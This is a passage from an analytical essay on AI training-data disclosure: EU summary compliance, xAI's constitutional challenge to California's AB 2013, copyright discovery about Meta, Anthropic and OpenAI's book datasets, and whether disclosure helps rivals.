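| Aleph Alpha, Kolibri-1 | A+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
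| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

No model from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI has a grade above C+. OpenAI signed the Code's copyright commitments and xAI told the Commission it had not, but xAI gets a better grade for usefulness than OpenAI.

Members of the group argued in March that if small teams can publish a good summary, rich companies can too. This argument answers complaints about the burden of compliance well, but it is weaker against the competitive case for secrecy, because an open-source developer that has already published its data has no secret to protect. Bria is a better counterexample because it sells models and still gets high grades. But it advertises its use of licensed pictures, so disclosure helps its sales, as it helps IBM's.

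AIAL also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it has found none. Google has 14 of them, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. Anthropic's are the Claude models numbered from 4.1 to 4.6. AIAL has found summaries for Opus 4.7 and many later models, so Anthropic seems to have started with its newer releases and not gone back. It might claim the 2027 deadline for the models without summaries if it regards them as updates to models from before August 2025. GPT-5, with which Open Future began its complaint, is on neither list. The GPT-5.2 summary can't count as a summary for GPT-5, because OpenAI wrote in it that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of an earlier model.

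This second list is preliminary, and it's weaker evidence of secrecy than it looks because it includes four of IBM's Granite models and two from Writer, the two companies with the highest scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Maynard also found no summary for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, although Moonshot's technical report says the model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, a more precise figure than the EU form requires. A company can be open about its models without filing the form, and filing it doesn't guarantee much disclosure.

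Some summaries may also have been missed, because there is no central register and developers publish them as PDFs, web pages or files in code repositories. Hugging Face put its summary for SmolLM3 in an interactive widget, and Maynard had to copy the answers out of the widget's source code.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office gained the power to fine developers on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, who founded a firm that represents AI developers in dealings with the office. Mätzler called the office's approach until then "very cooperative". The requests showed that the office now expected developers to have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied in some other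 way. Developers of models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could matter as much as the requests. A photographer reading OpenAI's summary can't tell whether a missing domain was left out of the training data or only left off the list. An employee could tell, and so could an official who demanded the records.

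In early December, AIAL said that the AI Office was still investigating the summaries and that developers that had not complied could face fines.

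## How confidentiality claims have fared in court

In a lawsuit, a developer usually has to explain why it is withholding information, whereas it may never have to explain a field left blank on an official form. A judge can ask what the secret is and who would gain from learning it, and opponents can demand the emails in which employees discussed it.

xAI went to court to keep facts about its training data from the public. Its case tests whether such facts deserve legal protection at all. Copyright holders took Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI to court, and the records they obtained show some of what those companies had been keeping quiet about.

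### The claim that California is taking property

xAI filed its challenge to AB 2013 against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, in the federal court for the Central District of California (case 2:25-cv-12295). One of its main arguments is that a trade secret is property, and that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution does not let a government take property for public use without paying for it.

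The US Supreme Court accepted the first part of this argument in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides, and a new law let the agency disclose much of it. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. It also recognised that disclosure destroys them, because the owner of a secret can't exclude anyone once everybody knows it. But the Court then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over each batch of data:

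| When Monsanto submitted the data | The law at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | A promise to keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Clear notice that the agency could disclose the data | No |

Monsanto had accepted the later terms in return for permission to sell. The Court also refused to block the law, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation. xAI argues that California offers no way to claim compensation.

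Applying *Monsanto* to AB 2013 would similarly divide xAI's models by release date. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, after the governor signed the law, so xAI offered them to Californians knowing that it would have to publish a summary. xAI has a stronger claim for Grok-1, which came out in November 2023, before legislators introduced the bill. But unlike the federal government in *Monsanto*, California never promised to keep the company's data confidential. xAI can point only to general laws against misusing trade secrets, and the Supreme Court found that a general secrecy statute did not protect the data Monsanto submitted before 1972.

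Hattingh also argues that because AI regulation barely existed when xAI began its work, the company could not reasonably assume that none would follow. California already required disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. But Hattingh accepts that a company can't go back and keep an old model out of California, which makes it hard to argue that xAI agreed to the law's terms for Grok-1.

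xAI argues first that AB 2013 is a "per se" taking, an outright seizure for which California would have to pay however good its reasons were. Courts usually apply this rule to physical property. xAI relies on a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a claim over a trade secret.

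xAI's fallback is that the law is a "regulatory" taking. Courts decide these claims with the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 case about a New York railway station. They weigh the economic harm to the owner, the character of the government's action, and what the owner could reasonably expect when it invested.

xAI has a useful precedent here. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of weight, for possible publication. A list like that is close to a recipe, which a "high-level summary" need not be.

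### What xAI failed to specify

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's enforcement while xAI's case continued. xAI did establish that it could sue. PPC Land (2026) reports that Bernal found a credible threat of enforcement because xAI had posted only a partial disclosure and California would not rule out acting against it. But to get an injunction, xAI also had to show that it was likely to win, and it did not do so on any of its three claims.

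On trade secrets, xAI had mostly described the industry instead of itself. Its complaint admitted that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" and argued that the differences were valuable. According to PPC Land, Bernal noted that xAI had not actually alleged any of the following about its own data:

- that it used datasets nobody else had
- that its datasets were much larger or smaller than its competitors'
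- that its cleaning methods were distinctive

xAI's motion for the injunction has the same weakness. Its examples of valuable sources, the legal site Justia and a collection of legal briefs, are things that a developer "may" use. xAI does not claim in the motion to use either. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal put the company's difficulty down to its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

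The judge needed specifics because the Ninth Circuit requires anyone claiming a trade secret to distinguish it from what people in the field generally know. xAI would have had to name a source or a method, explain why rivals lacked it, and show which part of the required summary would reveal it. The case depends on that last requirement, and evidence that datasets are valuable in general can't show what the summary would reveal.

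xAI's competitors have made its claim harder to prove. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their statements without suing. Sokhansanj points out that if California accepts statements that general, xAI will probably have to show why complying would cost it more than it cost them. xAI has also weakened its own position since the ruling by filling in the EU's form for Grok 4.5. It can't claim as a secret anything it published there, such as the size range of its data or its use of posts from X.

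### The free-speech claim

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, which can cover facts that a company would rather keep to itself. How easily a state can compel a disclosure depends mostly on which test the court applies:

| Test | What must be true for the law to survive | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and fits that interest very closely | xAI |
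| *Central Hudson* (1980) | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal applied it |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | Groups supporting California |

Both milder tests come from cases about advertising. In *Central Hudson*, the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by an electric utility. In *Zauderer*, a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require lawyers to mention those costs in such ads.

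Companies have had some success in avoiding *Zauderer*. According to Lawfare, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law on disclosures by crisis pregnancy centres because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked another California law, which required social media companies to report on how they moderated content. xAI argues that AB 2013 is just as objectionable. The comparison isn't very convincing, because the social media law required companies to report how they defined things like hate speech and extremism, which people dispute fiercely, while the source of a dataset is a much more ordinary fact.

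xAI also accused California of targeting a viewpoint, since a legislative document complained of data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". According to PPC Land, Bernal found that the phrase came from lobbying material by the California Labor Federation, not from the statute or any legislator. The judge saw no sign that California was trying to change what models say.

Bernal agreed with xAI that a law forcing a company to inform the public directly normally has to pass strict scrutiny. But the judge found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people facts that help them choose between products, and so applied the less strict *Central Hudson* test. Bernal found it hard to believe xAI's argument that no consumer could use facts about training data. However, the judge thought there was too little evidence to decide whether California was demanding more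 than it needed. As Chambers quotes the ruling, xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim but not a likelihood.

xAI has a reasonable complaint about that result. A state normally has to justify its limits on commercial speech, so a lack of evidence would seem to count against California. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises how xAI put the point on appeal. By its account, the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", and Bernal recognised that this was not enough but ruled for the state on speculation that it might find a better reason later. That leaves out Bernal's finding that the facts could help people decide which model to use, which is more than curiosity. But it does identify the weakest part of the ruling.

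### Vagueness, and what Bernal left undecided

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it requires, or if officials could enforce it however they liked. Apart from the missing definition of "high-level", xAI's best example of vagueness is a mismatch in the law's wording. AB 2013 applies to data used to train a system, which includes testing and fine-tuning, but it asks for a summary of the datasets used in the system's "development". xAI argues that this could cover many more datasets, including ones a developer obtained but never trained on. If xAI is right, the law could expose the failed experiments that a competitor would most like to avoid repeating.

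Bernal was not persuaded that the law was too vague. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and under Ninth Circuit precedent a list of required topics can give fair warning even if it isn't exhaustive. Bernal accepted that a court might have to decide whether the law covers systems a developer licenses from someone else, but xAI had not alleged that it operated any.

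*When Courts Become the Regulator*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that Judge Bernal did not rule the law constitutional. The judge also did not decide that xAI has no trade secrets, or that California could force it to publish one without paying. The ruling leaves open whether xAI's short statement of December 30 was good enough. Most of the dispute depends on how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, which the ruling also doesn't settle.

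### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the case in the lower court. In its opening brief in May, xAI called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It had already made the broader argument in March, in a brief to the Supreme Court. There xAI (2026) argued that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has "no limiting principle".

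In July, California Attorney General Bonta answered that AB 2013 gives consumers facts to help them choose a model and that this is "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The state also defended transparency as "an important governmental interest" (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

Several groups filed briefs in support of California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and organisations, compared the summary to an ingredient label and asked the court to apply the relaxed test from *Zauderer*. They emphasised that the law does not make a developer hand over its datasets, algorithms or source code. The Knight First Amendment Institute also argued for a relaxed test and said the law did not appear to place an undue burden on xAI's speech. The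 Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, joined one of the briefs and argued that basic facts about training data can help reveal market concentration.

Commenting on the case, Swift (2026) contrasts the ingredient label with xAI's own comparison, the secret formula for Coca-Cola. The label and the secret formula have coexisted for decades because Coca-Cola lists its ingredients on every can but covers the most valuable ones with a phrase like "natural flavors". A training-data summary could likewise describe the most valuable data only in general terms.

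The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, Popular AI reports. The question is difficult for California because a state that may require any fact that could help someone choose a product could presumably also require the exact data mixture or the training method. *Zauderer* sets one limit by ruling out unduly burdensome disclosures, and the Fifth Amendment might set another by making the state pay for a real secret. But a court can apply either limit only if it knows how much detail the state wants, which California has not specified.

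xAI's position has the opposite problem, because it's hard to see which disclosure laws would survive it. Sokhansanj thinks the same reasoning could constrain ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* adds that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could undermine California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, which concern the safety of frontier models. A win for xAI on property or vagueness would probably threaten fewer laws. Even Bernal's middle test worries the law's supporters, because it gives companies a firmer basis for suing and delaying new rules.

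The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal directly concerns only temporary relief, so a decision may not settle whether the law is constitutional.

### How plaintiffs can see data that the public can't

In the copyright suits, by contrast, secrecy is easy to get at the start but becomes harder to keep. During discovery, the early stage when each side collects evidence from the other, a protective order lets a company mark what it hands over as confidential. The other side's lawyers and experts may study the material for the lawsuit, as the newspapers' lawyers could in OpenAI's secure room, but they may not publish it or pass it on. Judges often approve these orders before anyone has argued about a particular document, and frequently because both sides have agreed to them.

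The rules become stricter when lawyers want to quote a confidential document in a court filing. The public has a general right to read court records, so the company must ask the judge to seal the passage and explain what harm disclosure would do. If the filing bears closely on the merits of the case, judges in the Ninth Circuit require "compelling reasons" to seal it. A trade secret can qualify, but the court held in *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006) that embarrassment and the risk of further lawsuits are not enough on their own.

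A company that asks a court to seal material must give a specific reason for sealing each passage, and the judge can read both the passage and the reason. When OpenAI explained why it was withholding details about GPT-4, no outsider could check its reasons against the withheld details in this way.

### Meta and LibGen

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta in San Francisco for training its Llama models on their books. By the end of 2024 they had obtained internal messages about LibGen, an online library of pirated books and articles. They wanted to use the messages to expand their complaint, and Meta asked Judge Vince Chhabria to seal large parts of the filings.

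On January 8, 2025, Judge Chhabria refused nearly all of Meta's request to hide passages, calling it "preposterous". The judge found that the request was "designed to avoid negative publicity" rather than to protect business information that competitors could use. Chhabria quoted one of the passages, in which an employee warned that media coverage of the company's use of "a dataset we know to be pirated" could undermine Meta's position in negotiations with regulators.

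Judge Chhabria's explanation is unusually good evidence because he was independent and had read both the material Meta wanted to keep secret and its reason for doing so. But it covers only why Meta wanted to seal court papers in 2025, not why it had left LibGen out of its descriptions of Llama when it released the models.

In an email that became public the following month, Sony Theakanath, a director of product management at Meta, wrote to a senior colleague about using LibGen for Llama 3 and listed ways to reduce the legal risk. One was to remove files "clearly marked as pirated/stolen". Another was secrecy: "We would not disclose use of Libgen datasets used to train." Theakanath wrote that the AI team had received approval after raising the matter with "MZ", apparently Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

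The email proves a motive to hide at least this one fact, because a person involved in the decision wrote down the plan to stay silent and the legal worry behind it, at the time and in private. The email also helps explain why Meta published the rough proportions of Llama 3's training data but named no sources. It doesn't show why Meta had stopped naming its sources with Llama 2, though the same worry is an obvious guess.

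The authors' lawyers calculated that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from pirate libraries through a site called Anna's Archive, which shows how much Meta wanted the books. A message from Meta researcher Frank Zhang shows that someone also wanted to conceal the copying. Zhang described avoiding Facebook's own servers so that nobody could trace the downloads back to them.

Meta removed copyright notices from books before training on them, and the authors suing it alleged that it did so to conceal infringement. That may be true, but the removal doesn't prove it, because developers also have a technical reason to delete thousands of nearly identical pages that add very little to training. Chhabria ruled for Meta on this claim in June 2025.

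Two days earlier, Chhabria had also ruled that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use, largely because the authors had not presented good evidence that it harmed the market for their work. Thirteen authors later asked for permission to appeal, noting that judges had already reached different conclusions, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. So a company can hide a practice for fear of legal trouble and then win in court. The secrecy still mattered to the authors, because they could not have tested their claim properly without knowing where Meta got the books.

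### Anthropic's two book collections

*Bartz v. Anthropic* revealed even more about where a developer's books came from. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup set out the pirated collections that Anthropic had downloaded:

| Collection | When Anthropic downloaded it | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Books3 | Early 2021 | 196,640 |
| LibGen | June 2021 | At least 5 million |
| Pirate Library Mirror | July 2022 | At least 2 million |

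Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from pirated copies. The writers had sued over Books3, which researchers already knew well, and learned about the much larger collections through discovery. This is strong evidence that secrecy had the effect its critics complain of, because most of the writers whose books were in them could not have learned of the copying from anything Anthropic had published.

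The case is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motive for secrecy. Alsup quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "legal/practice/business slog" of obtaining books lawfully. Avoiding that slog is a reason to download the books, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic kept quiet about it afterwards. The company may have wanted to avoid lawsuits, or it may have been following a general habit of disclosing nothing about its data.

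Anthropic staff were more direct about the company's later effort to buy and scan books, which they called Project Panama. In a planning document, they wrote, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The document was among newly unsealed records from the case that the Washington Post reported on in January 2026.

That sentence proves that Anthropic wanted to hide the project, but not why. Alsup had found that buying and scanning printed books was lawful, so Anthropic faced less legal risk than it did over LibGen. Its staff may have expected other companies to copy the idea, publishers to object, or the press to criticize them because the scanning destroyed the books. A competitive motive is believable because, although printed books are easy to buy, the amount Anthropic spent on them would have shown rivals how useful it thought they were.

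### OpenAI's deleted datasets

The GPT-3 paper barely described two book collections, Books1 and Books2. Authors who sued OpenAI in New York believe that both came from LibGen. Business Insider reported in May 2024 that OpenAI at first resisted their lawyers' questions about the datasets on grounds of confidentiality, then revealed that it had deleted all its copies. The two employees who had put the collections together had left the company.

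OpenAI said that it stopped training on two collections of books in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because it no longer used them. The first authors sued it about a year later. The explanation is plausible, since companies do delete old files, but it is at least a striking coincidence that OpenAI deleted only the books. It told the authors' lawyers that it had not deleted any of the other data it used to train GPT-3.

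The authors then asked for internal messages about the deletion, and OpenAI argued that its reasons were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over many of the messages. She held that it could not offer "non-use" as a reason for the deletion and later claim that the reason was privileged. OpenAI disagreed and said it would appeal.

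Privilege differs from trade secrecy because it exists to let people speak frankly to their lawyers, and innocent companies rely on it too. OpenAI's change of position makes its original explanation harder to accept, but it doesn't prove that the company was destroying evidence, since it could also have deleted the datasets as a cautious decision to stop holding pirated books. Messages written at the time could show which explanation is right, as Theakanath's email did for Meta. But the full contents of the datasets can't be recovered from those messages, so an author whose novel was in Books2 may never be able to confirm it.

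## How much disclosure would help a rival

xAI failed to suspend AB 2013 largely because it described the harm from disclosure only in general terms. The competitive case for secrecy assumes that a rival who reads a withheld detail can build a better model, or build the same one more cheaply. This is true of some details and plainly false of others.

### What a rival could do with each detail

A detail is worth something to a rival only if it changes what the rival does. Roughly in order of value, from lowest to highest:

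| Detail | What a rival could do with it | Likely value |
|---|---|---|
| Broad data categories | Confirm that others also use web pages, books and code | Almost none |
| Size band | Confirm that others also use a lot of data | Almost none |
| List of scraped domains | Look for sites it lacks, then test them | Small, unless some sites are unusual |
| Exact proportions | Skip many of its own experiments with mixtures | Moderate |
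| Filtering rules | Apply them to data it already has | Moderate to large |
| Architecture | Copy a design that works at full scale | Moderate to large |
| Full training recipe | Train a similar model without the failed attempts | Very large |

Suppose a developer is about to spend $500 million on a training run, and a competitor publishes a technique that gives the same result with 20% less computing. The developer can either save $100 million or spend the full $500 million and get a model that would otherwise have cost $625 million.

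Now suppose the competitor publishes only that it trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, which is true of every frontier developer. The developer already expected this, so it still spends $500 million to train the same model.

Most details fall somewhere in between, partly because the rival may already know them. A rough formula is:

V = (1 − k) × (sC − a)

V is the detail's expected value to the rival, C is the cost of the rival's training run, s is the share of that cost the detail would save, a is the cost of adapting the detail, and k is the chance that the rival already knows it. If the 20% technique costs $10 million to adapt and there is a 50% chance that the rival already uses it, V is $45 million.

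A list of domains is worth much less than that to a rival that has already crawled most of the web. If the rival already knows 390,000 of the 400,000 domains, it still has to find out which of the other 10,000 are good, because the EU's list doesn't weight the domains. Filtering rules are more useful because the rival can run them on its own data the same week. Exact proportions don't transfer quite as well, because the best mixture depends on how much good data of each kind a developer has.

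### How much of a lead comes from secret methods

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure what companies' private methods are worth. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation divides the score into parts:

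ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + shared progress + company + model

Here y is the score and C is now the training compute. The left side rises by β, about 0.79, each time compute grows tenfold. A company with a high "company" term gets better results than its compute and release dates predict, which the researchers call its secret sauce.

At the frontier, compute explains 80% to 90% of performance. The best model in the first year of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between them the left side of the equation rose by about 2.5. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and the difference between the two companies only 0.3. (GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which took away 1.3.)

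This seems to weaken the competitive case, because disclosure doesn't give a rival more chips, but even a small part of the score can be worth a lot of money. By the same equation, an advantage of 0.3 is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.3/0.79), or about 2.4. A rival that gained the full advantage could get the result of a $500 million run for about $210 million.

I would not lean on the 2.4 too heavily.

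The study's estimate of OpenAI's advantage over small developers is too imprecise to rule out no advantage. Its compute figures for large closed models are one website's estimates, because the companies don't publish them. The company term also includes engineering skill, which a rival can't copy from a document. The study leaves out reasoning models, where private methods may matter more.

The differences are much bigger below the frontier. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found some developers up to 61 times as efficient with compute as others, so secret methods seem to help most in making models with little compute. They also found that efficiency varied 41-fold among models after allowing for which company made them and when. If a company can't reliably repeat its own best result, a rival with its notes may struggle to do so too.

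### How long rivals took to match GPT-4 and o1

Rivals needed about a year to match GPT-4 without published details of how it was built. In late March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Willison (2024) remarked in *The king is dead* that it had taken that long for anyone else to catch up. An updated GPT-4 soon retook the lead, but The Decoder reported that even Anthropic's small Haiku model was about as good as the original GPT-4, at roughly a tenth of the price. Willison's annual review, quoted in OODA Loop's *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, counted 18 organisations with models that ranked above the original by the end of 2024.

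Rivals took about a year to match GPT-4, whose details OpenAI withheld, but they took about as long to match GPT-3, which it had described. OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, compute and data proportions in mid-2020, and AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1, a model of about the same size with comparable results, in August 2021. Rivals had more money and more reason to hurry in 2023, so the comparison can't show that secrecy was useless. It does suggest that other obstacles, such as getting chips and money, mattered at least as much as not knowing how the model was built.

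Some of GPT-4's details may not have stayed secret for the whole year anyway. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it presented as the model's design: about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which the model used about 280 billion for each token, and 13 trillion tokens of training data. OpenAI never confirmed this. With the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the alleged figures give:

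6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that estimate may draw on the leak. Some writers now treat the leaked size as fact, for example in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 about eight months after the leak. A rival could have used the information in that time, but there is no good public evidence that anyone did. The alleged design was a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each token. Google researchers had published models of that kind years earlier, so a rival would mainly have learned that OpenAI thought the idea worth using at that scale.

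OpenAI's lead with o1, its first reasoning model, was shorter. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, puts it at 4.3 months, from the release of o1-preview on September 12, 2024, to the release of DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025. OpenAI hid the chain of thought and published no recipe, but it announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, which gave other researchers a starting point. A company can't sell a new ability while hiding that the ability exists. Willison (2025) notes in *2025* that reasoning has since become a signature feature of models from nearly every other major laboratory.

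Rivals sometimes catch up too quickly for copying to be the explanation. Goldman (2024) reported in *Anthropic’s rivalry with OpenAI heats up* that Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and that Anthropic said its model was better. Nobody could study a competitor's model, change plans and train a new one in a month, so Anthropic must have been working on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in parallel.

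Benchmarks can also make a company's commercial lead look shorter than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but matching o1's benchmark scores clearly didn't win DeepSeek all of OpenAI's customers. They think newer open models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money.

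### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests, some of them private. It has assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka looked up when a public closed model first reached each open model's score.

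| Source | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Four months, or six on a stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Four to six months on public benchmarks, eight to ten on private ones |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About six months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

The short estimates probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's main figure generously counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. Developers can also train for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, which would explain why the lag nearly doubles on private ones. The leading companies don't release all their best models, so their true lead is longer than any of these estimates.

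The sources disagree about whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, and the WeirdML team thinks the gap has widened since DeepSeek-R1. In cybersecurity, though, the British AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a figure near the top of the newer range.

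### Developers that publish a lot

The developers that disclose most do not seem to have been harmed by it. IBM, which had the highest transparency score in 2025, still sells its models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, publishes the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models, and the Swiss AI Initiative has done the same for Apertus. But none of these developers had a frontier model, and a company like OpenAI has little reason to copy how Apertus was made.

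DeepSeek is a better test, because its models have been close enough to the frontier to be worth copying. It publishes its weights and detailed technical reports, though not its training data. Competitors have used this material. Moonshot AI's report on its July 2025 model, Kimi K2, describes an architecture similar to the one DeepSeek published for DeepSeek-V3. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and by December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the field.

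DeepSeek lost its lead among open-weight developers to companies that could read its papers, which is what defenders of secrecy warn about. It's hard to say how much the papers contributed, because Moonshot and Z.ai also made improvements of their own. Both companies publish their weights too, so DeepSeek can learn from them.

Even developers that give their models away tend to withhold the data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included it. These companies may consider filtering rules and proportions more valuable than architecture, in which case the middle of the ranking above should be reversed. Or they may withhold the recipe because they are worried about copyright suits.

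### Staff moves and distillation

An engineer who changes employers can take far more than a public summary would contain, including which experiments failed and why. The dismissal of xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI shows how hard this is to stop. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin permanently dismissed the suit on June 15, 2026, finding that it would be "futile" to continue.

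By then the suit was mainly about Xuechen Li, a former senior xAI engineer whom OpenAI had interviewed. xAI alleged that OpenAI had encouraged Li to reveal secrets about Grok. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Lin's answer that asking candidates about their previous work is "a routine part of the hiring process". Lin said xAI needed more than that to suggest wrongdoing.

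Lin ruled on what xAI could plausibly allege, so the decision doesn't establish that OpenAI learned nothing from xAI's former staff. But it leaves companies fairly free to interview each other's engineers. If the leading American developers already learn a good deal about one another this way, a public summary would add little. A developer abroad that can't easily hire those engineers would learn more from it.

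Distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities without knowing its recipe. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. Withholding a parameter count or a list of data sources does not prevent this, though hiding the chain of thought probably helps. If distillation explains much of how quickly rivals have caught up, their speed is weak evidence about the value of recipes, because they may not have needed to know them.

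### Whether everyone trains on the same data

Open Future expects that developers would list nearly the same domains if they filled in the EU's form properly, but xAI argues that its choice of sources gives it an advantage.

These claims are more compatible than they look. Open Future writes about the bulk of pre-training, while xAI's best examples are specialised sources, such as a collection of legal briefs. Even if two developers shared 98% of their text, the other 2% could make a real difference to the quality of their models, especially if they used it late in training.

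The efficiency study gives xAI some support. It found Microsoft about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on filtered and synthetic text. But the study can't separate the effect of data from other causes, and a developer can make a model look efficient by choosing data that suits the test.

### Why fast catch-up cuts both ways

A critic can point to a gap of three or four months and conclude that secrecy doesn't work. A defender can reply that the gap would be one month without it. Both are consistent with the evidence, because the value of secrecy is a difference between two numbers:

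value of secrecy = π × (T with secrecy − T with disclosure)

Nearly all the catch-up times since 2023 measure only T, the lead in months, with secrecy. Nobody has observed T without secrecy for a frontier model.

Shortening a developer's lead even slightly could be expensive. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month. If 5% of this depended on having a better model than its rivals, each month of lead would be worth about $270 million, ignoring costs. A disclosure that shortened the lead by two weeks would then cost Anthropic about $135 million. The harm depends on how much a particular disclosure shortens the lead, if at all, which can't be determined from the average gap.

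The AI Office could get better evidence by demanding data records from several developers and comparing them in confidence, which would show how far their sources overlap. Researchers could then train small models with and without the sources that differ. To test other details, they could give two teams the same budget and goal, and show only one team a competitor's old architecture or filtering rules. The difference in the compute the teams needed would be a direct estimate of s, the share of the cost that the detail saves.

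Companies also have useful evidence. They know how much they spent on failed experiments and whether their engineers changed anything after reading a competitor's summary or the alleged GPT-4 details. A developer that wants to keep a particular fact secret could show this evidence to a regulator or judge in confidence.
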